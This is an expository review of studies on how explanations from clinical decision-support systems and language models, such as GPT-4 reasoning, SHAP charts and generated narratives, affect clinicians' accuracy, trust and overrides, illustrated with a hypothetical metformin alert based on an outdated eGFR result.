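Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what a computer that gave medical advice should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 requirements from −2 to +2, with positive scores meaning the requirement was important. They rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, and rated never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45.

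Of these physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the rest were the 41% who replied from a sample of doctors linked to Stanford. Nearly half the physicians had no experience with computers, so many of them were judging a program they could only imagine.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) also valued explanation as a way to get expert systems accepted. But an explanation that persuades a doctor to follow the advice helps the patient only when the advice is right.

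Physicians also may not use what they say they want. In *Physician response to computer reminders*, McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980) tested a system that reminded clinicians about events in a patient's record that might need action. The reminders led clinicians to order more tests and change more treatments. Adding references to the medical literature made no significant difference, and the physicians didn't read any of the cited articles, although the researchers kept copies nearby. This is only a partial test of explanations, because a reference doesn't explain why a reminder applies to a particular patient.

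### What to measure

An explanation can affect at least five things:

| Outcome | Example from the metformin case |
|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | The clinician drops the order when the eGFR really is 27 |
| Rejecting wrong advice | The clinician notices that the engine used an old result |
| Confidence | The clinician is surer when right than when wrong |
| Time | The clinician decides in ten seconds or in a minute |
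| Understanding | The clinician can predict the answer for a new patient with an eGFR of 44 |

A satisfaction rating records how a reader feels about the text, so it measures none of these. Someone who has just accepted bad advice may feel very satisfied. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, the heart specialists and other staff interviewed strongly supported charts made with SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Yet one of them said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Another liked the chart because it matched what they would have guessed, but matching a wrong guess is a poor reason to trust a chart.

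*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested members of the public and medical students, and found that format often had more effect than content on how well they felt they understood an explanation and how much they trusted it. Participants tended to prefer text. The machining engineers who preferred a narrator's reports to a template may have shared this preference, and we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have replaced the right tools.

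Acceptance is a better measure because it records behaviour. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) found that clinicians accepted a system's advice more when it came with a clinical explanation than with a SHAP chart or the result alone. This is an improvement only if the advice was good, since acceptance also includes following bad advice.

### Radiologists with and without reasoning

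*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others received either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or its single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

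Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list.

Part of this lead came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The reasoning still helped after a statistical model adjusted for this difference, but it showed no benefit when the analysis was limited to cases where GPT-4's accuracy was the same in every format. That analysis had fewer cases, so an effect was also harder to detect.

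Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list:

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis, so the benefit of showing the reasoning seems to come from their accepting correct advice more often.

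The list did much worse. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers stop considering other options because the five listed seem complete. Yet the radiologists found all three formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

The reasoning was also longer, averaging 189 words compared with 63 for the plain diagnosis. At 250 words a minute, it would take about 45 seconds to read instead of 15. That may be acceptable for a difficult scan, but not for every drug alert. Clinicians who override nearly every interaction alert, like those Alanazi and colleagues studied, would probably not read that much.

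### Experts and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 153 primary care physicians with 623 people who had no medical training. The physicians named skin diseases from photographs, while the untrained participants decided whether a mole was a melanoma. Everyone saw an AI model's prediction, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

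The model's advice influenced members of the public more when it included the generated text. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with the text and 8.6 points with the prediction alone, while incorrect advice lowered it by 21.1 points with the text and 14.6 points without it.

Let $c$ be the share of cases in which the advice is right, $g$ the gain in accuracy when it is right and $l$ the loss when it is wrong. The overall gain is:

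$$\text{net gain} = c\,g - (1-c)\,l$$

The model was right in 10 of every 12 cases, so the text produced a net gain of about 7.7 points, compared with about 4.8 for the prediction alone. If people reacted the same way regardless of the model's accuracy, the text would do better whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time.

A hybrid system should be right far more often than that, so persuasive text could improve its readers' average accuracy. It might prevent some of the mistaken overrides of kidney alerts at the Harvard practices. But average accuracy counts every error equally, and giving metformin to a patient with an eGFR of 27 is much worse than delaying it for someone who could take it. The harm from persuasive text also occurs when the reader is the last person who could catch the mistake.

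Physicians reacted differently. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the generated text and 25.8 with the prediction alone. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation, but chance could easily explain the difference. With the text, however, physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better than when they worked without AI.

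Wrong advice barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would have had the same score.

Other studies of skin cancer are more favourable. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence compared with ordinary AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy improved too. Explanations can therefore help experts, at least when they point to image features that the experts can check.

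All these studies tested explanations of learned models. None measured how a generated explanation of a written rule affects overrides, which a hospital would most want to know when choosing a system to generate those explanations.

### Good ratings and no better decisions

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts which patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and explains each prediction in prose. A language model scored these narratives 0.807 out of 1 for overall quality, compared with 0.558 for a text version of the SHAP output. The researchers have not yet tested the narratives on clinicians.

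The overall score is the average of four ratings. The grader rated the narratives much higher on usefulness (0.823 against 0.502) and on helping the reader make sense of the case (0.793 against 0.270). The two were almost equal on faithfulness to what drove the prediction (0.761 against 0.753).

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text of this kind improves decisions. A learned model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained the forecasts. The same two language models then acted as the readers, making 2,730 judgments in five experiments. The table gives their accuracy.

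| Task | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off a forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in a test that included irrelevant explanations | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts, with or without explanations | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast with corrupted inputs was unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

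Chance could explain the differences in the first four rows. The experiments showed no clear benefit, but they were too small to rule out a modest one.

The second experiment also tested a placebo, an explanation written for a different week, which should have been useless. Accuracy with the placebo was 45.8%. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raised confidence regardless of its content. The effect was small, though, and the rise with the placebo narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

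These results are compatible with *NEURON*'s because the two studies measured different things. In *NEURON*, one grader rated how useful a text seemed, while Lukassen and colleagues counted correct answers. They also used a method of writing explanations that had rated highly for quality in their earlier work, so well-rated text can still fail to help.

Language models are an imperfect substitute for people, and these two are now old, so a current model might notice more of the corrupted forecasts. Lukassen and colleagues think fluent prose could sway people more easily than language models. It did sway members of the public in Xu's experiment, but the radiologists who read GPT-4's reasoning were no more likely to follow its mistakes.

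### A wrong fact in good prose

The fifth experiment most closely resembles what can go wrong in a hybrid system. The researchers made past electricity use look too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. The forecasting model processed these inputs normally, and the narrators described the result faithfully without mentioning that the inputs were odd. Readers called 85% of the corrupted forecasts reliable when they had the text, compared with 70% when they didn't. They also called slightly more of the sound forecasts reliable with the text, so it seems to have made them less suspicious in general.

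If the engine approved metformin using the March eGFR of 52 instead of December's 27, a narrator could write:

> Metformin can be started. The patient has type 2 diabetes, and the eGFR of 52 is above the range in which the label advises against starting the drug.

Every claim in the explanation matches the decision record, so a claim-by-claim check would find no errors. But the explanation sounds as if somebody had considered the patient's kidneys, when the software had only compared one outdated number with a threshold. A clinician who vaguely remembered a bad result in December might think the explanation had already accounted for it.

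Many systems show nothing when the rules allow an order, so a hospital that starts explaining approvals may create a new risk. It could limit generated text to refusals, where the clinician already has a reason to look for a mistake. Even then, a persuasive refusal based on an old result could discourage a clinician who has seen the new result from overriding the refusal.

### Changing the screen

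The easiest remedy is to show the facts before the explanation. For metformin, the first line might be "eGFR 52, March 2026", taken directly from the decision record. The clinician would then see the age of the result before reading any argument based on it.

This probably isn't enough by itself. The readers in the fifth experiment could see the corrupted inputs and still missed most of the problems. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, though they haven't tested it. Ordinary code could produce a similar warning from a patient's record, such as "This result is nine months old" or "A newer eGFR of 27 exists". But if the software can find the newer result, it should give that result to the engine in the first place. The warning is most useful where the software can detect a possible problem but can't resolve it, for example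 when a note mentions a recent kidney test without giving the value.

The screen could also show a notice of what the rules did not check. For the four metformin rules, it might read "This check did not cover liver disease or metabolic acidosis." This could help because readers may assume that a tidy list of reasons is complete, as the result with the list of five diagnoses suggests. The hospital should write the notice when it writes the rules, because a narrator could leave something out. If the same notice appears on every order, clinicians will probably stop reading it, so the software could show it only when one of the unchecked conditions appears in the record.

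Another approach is to make readers commit to their own answer before they see the advice. Xu and colleagues recommend this because showing the AI's answer first tended to make people more deferential. Among physicians who read generated explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first, but each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research in which early suggestions improved diagnoses and late ones did little. A metformin alert already appears after the clinician has chosen the drug, so the order matters more for systems that suggest treatments in advance.

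A system can also require a response. Litzelman (1993) describes reminders generated from more than 1,400 rules, with a printed report that explained the rule behind each one. Physicians who didn't order a recommended test had to select a reason. For metformin, a question about the fact most likely to be wrong, such as "Is the March eGFR still the latest?", would be more useful than a general request for a reason. If the question appeared on every order, physicians would soon click through it out of habit, as with the override menu at the Japanese hospital.

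None of these studies tested the first two remedies on clinicians, but a hospital could do so with simulated patients. It could randomly assign clinicians to see either a short template or a generated explanation, and include some cases in which the engine had used an outdated result. It would need about 120 of those cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 15% in the share of errors caught, and more if each clinician saw several. It should also include cases where the rules are right, because a screen that makes clinicians doubt everything would lead them to catch the outdated results but also to override correct refusals.
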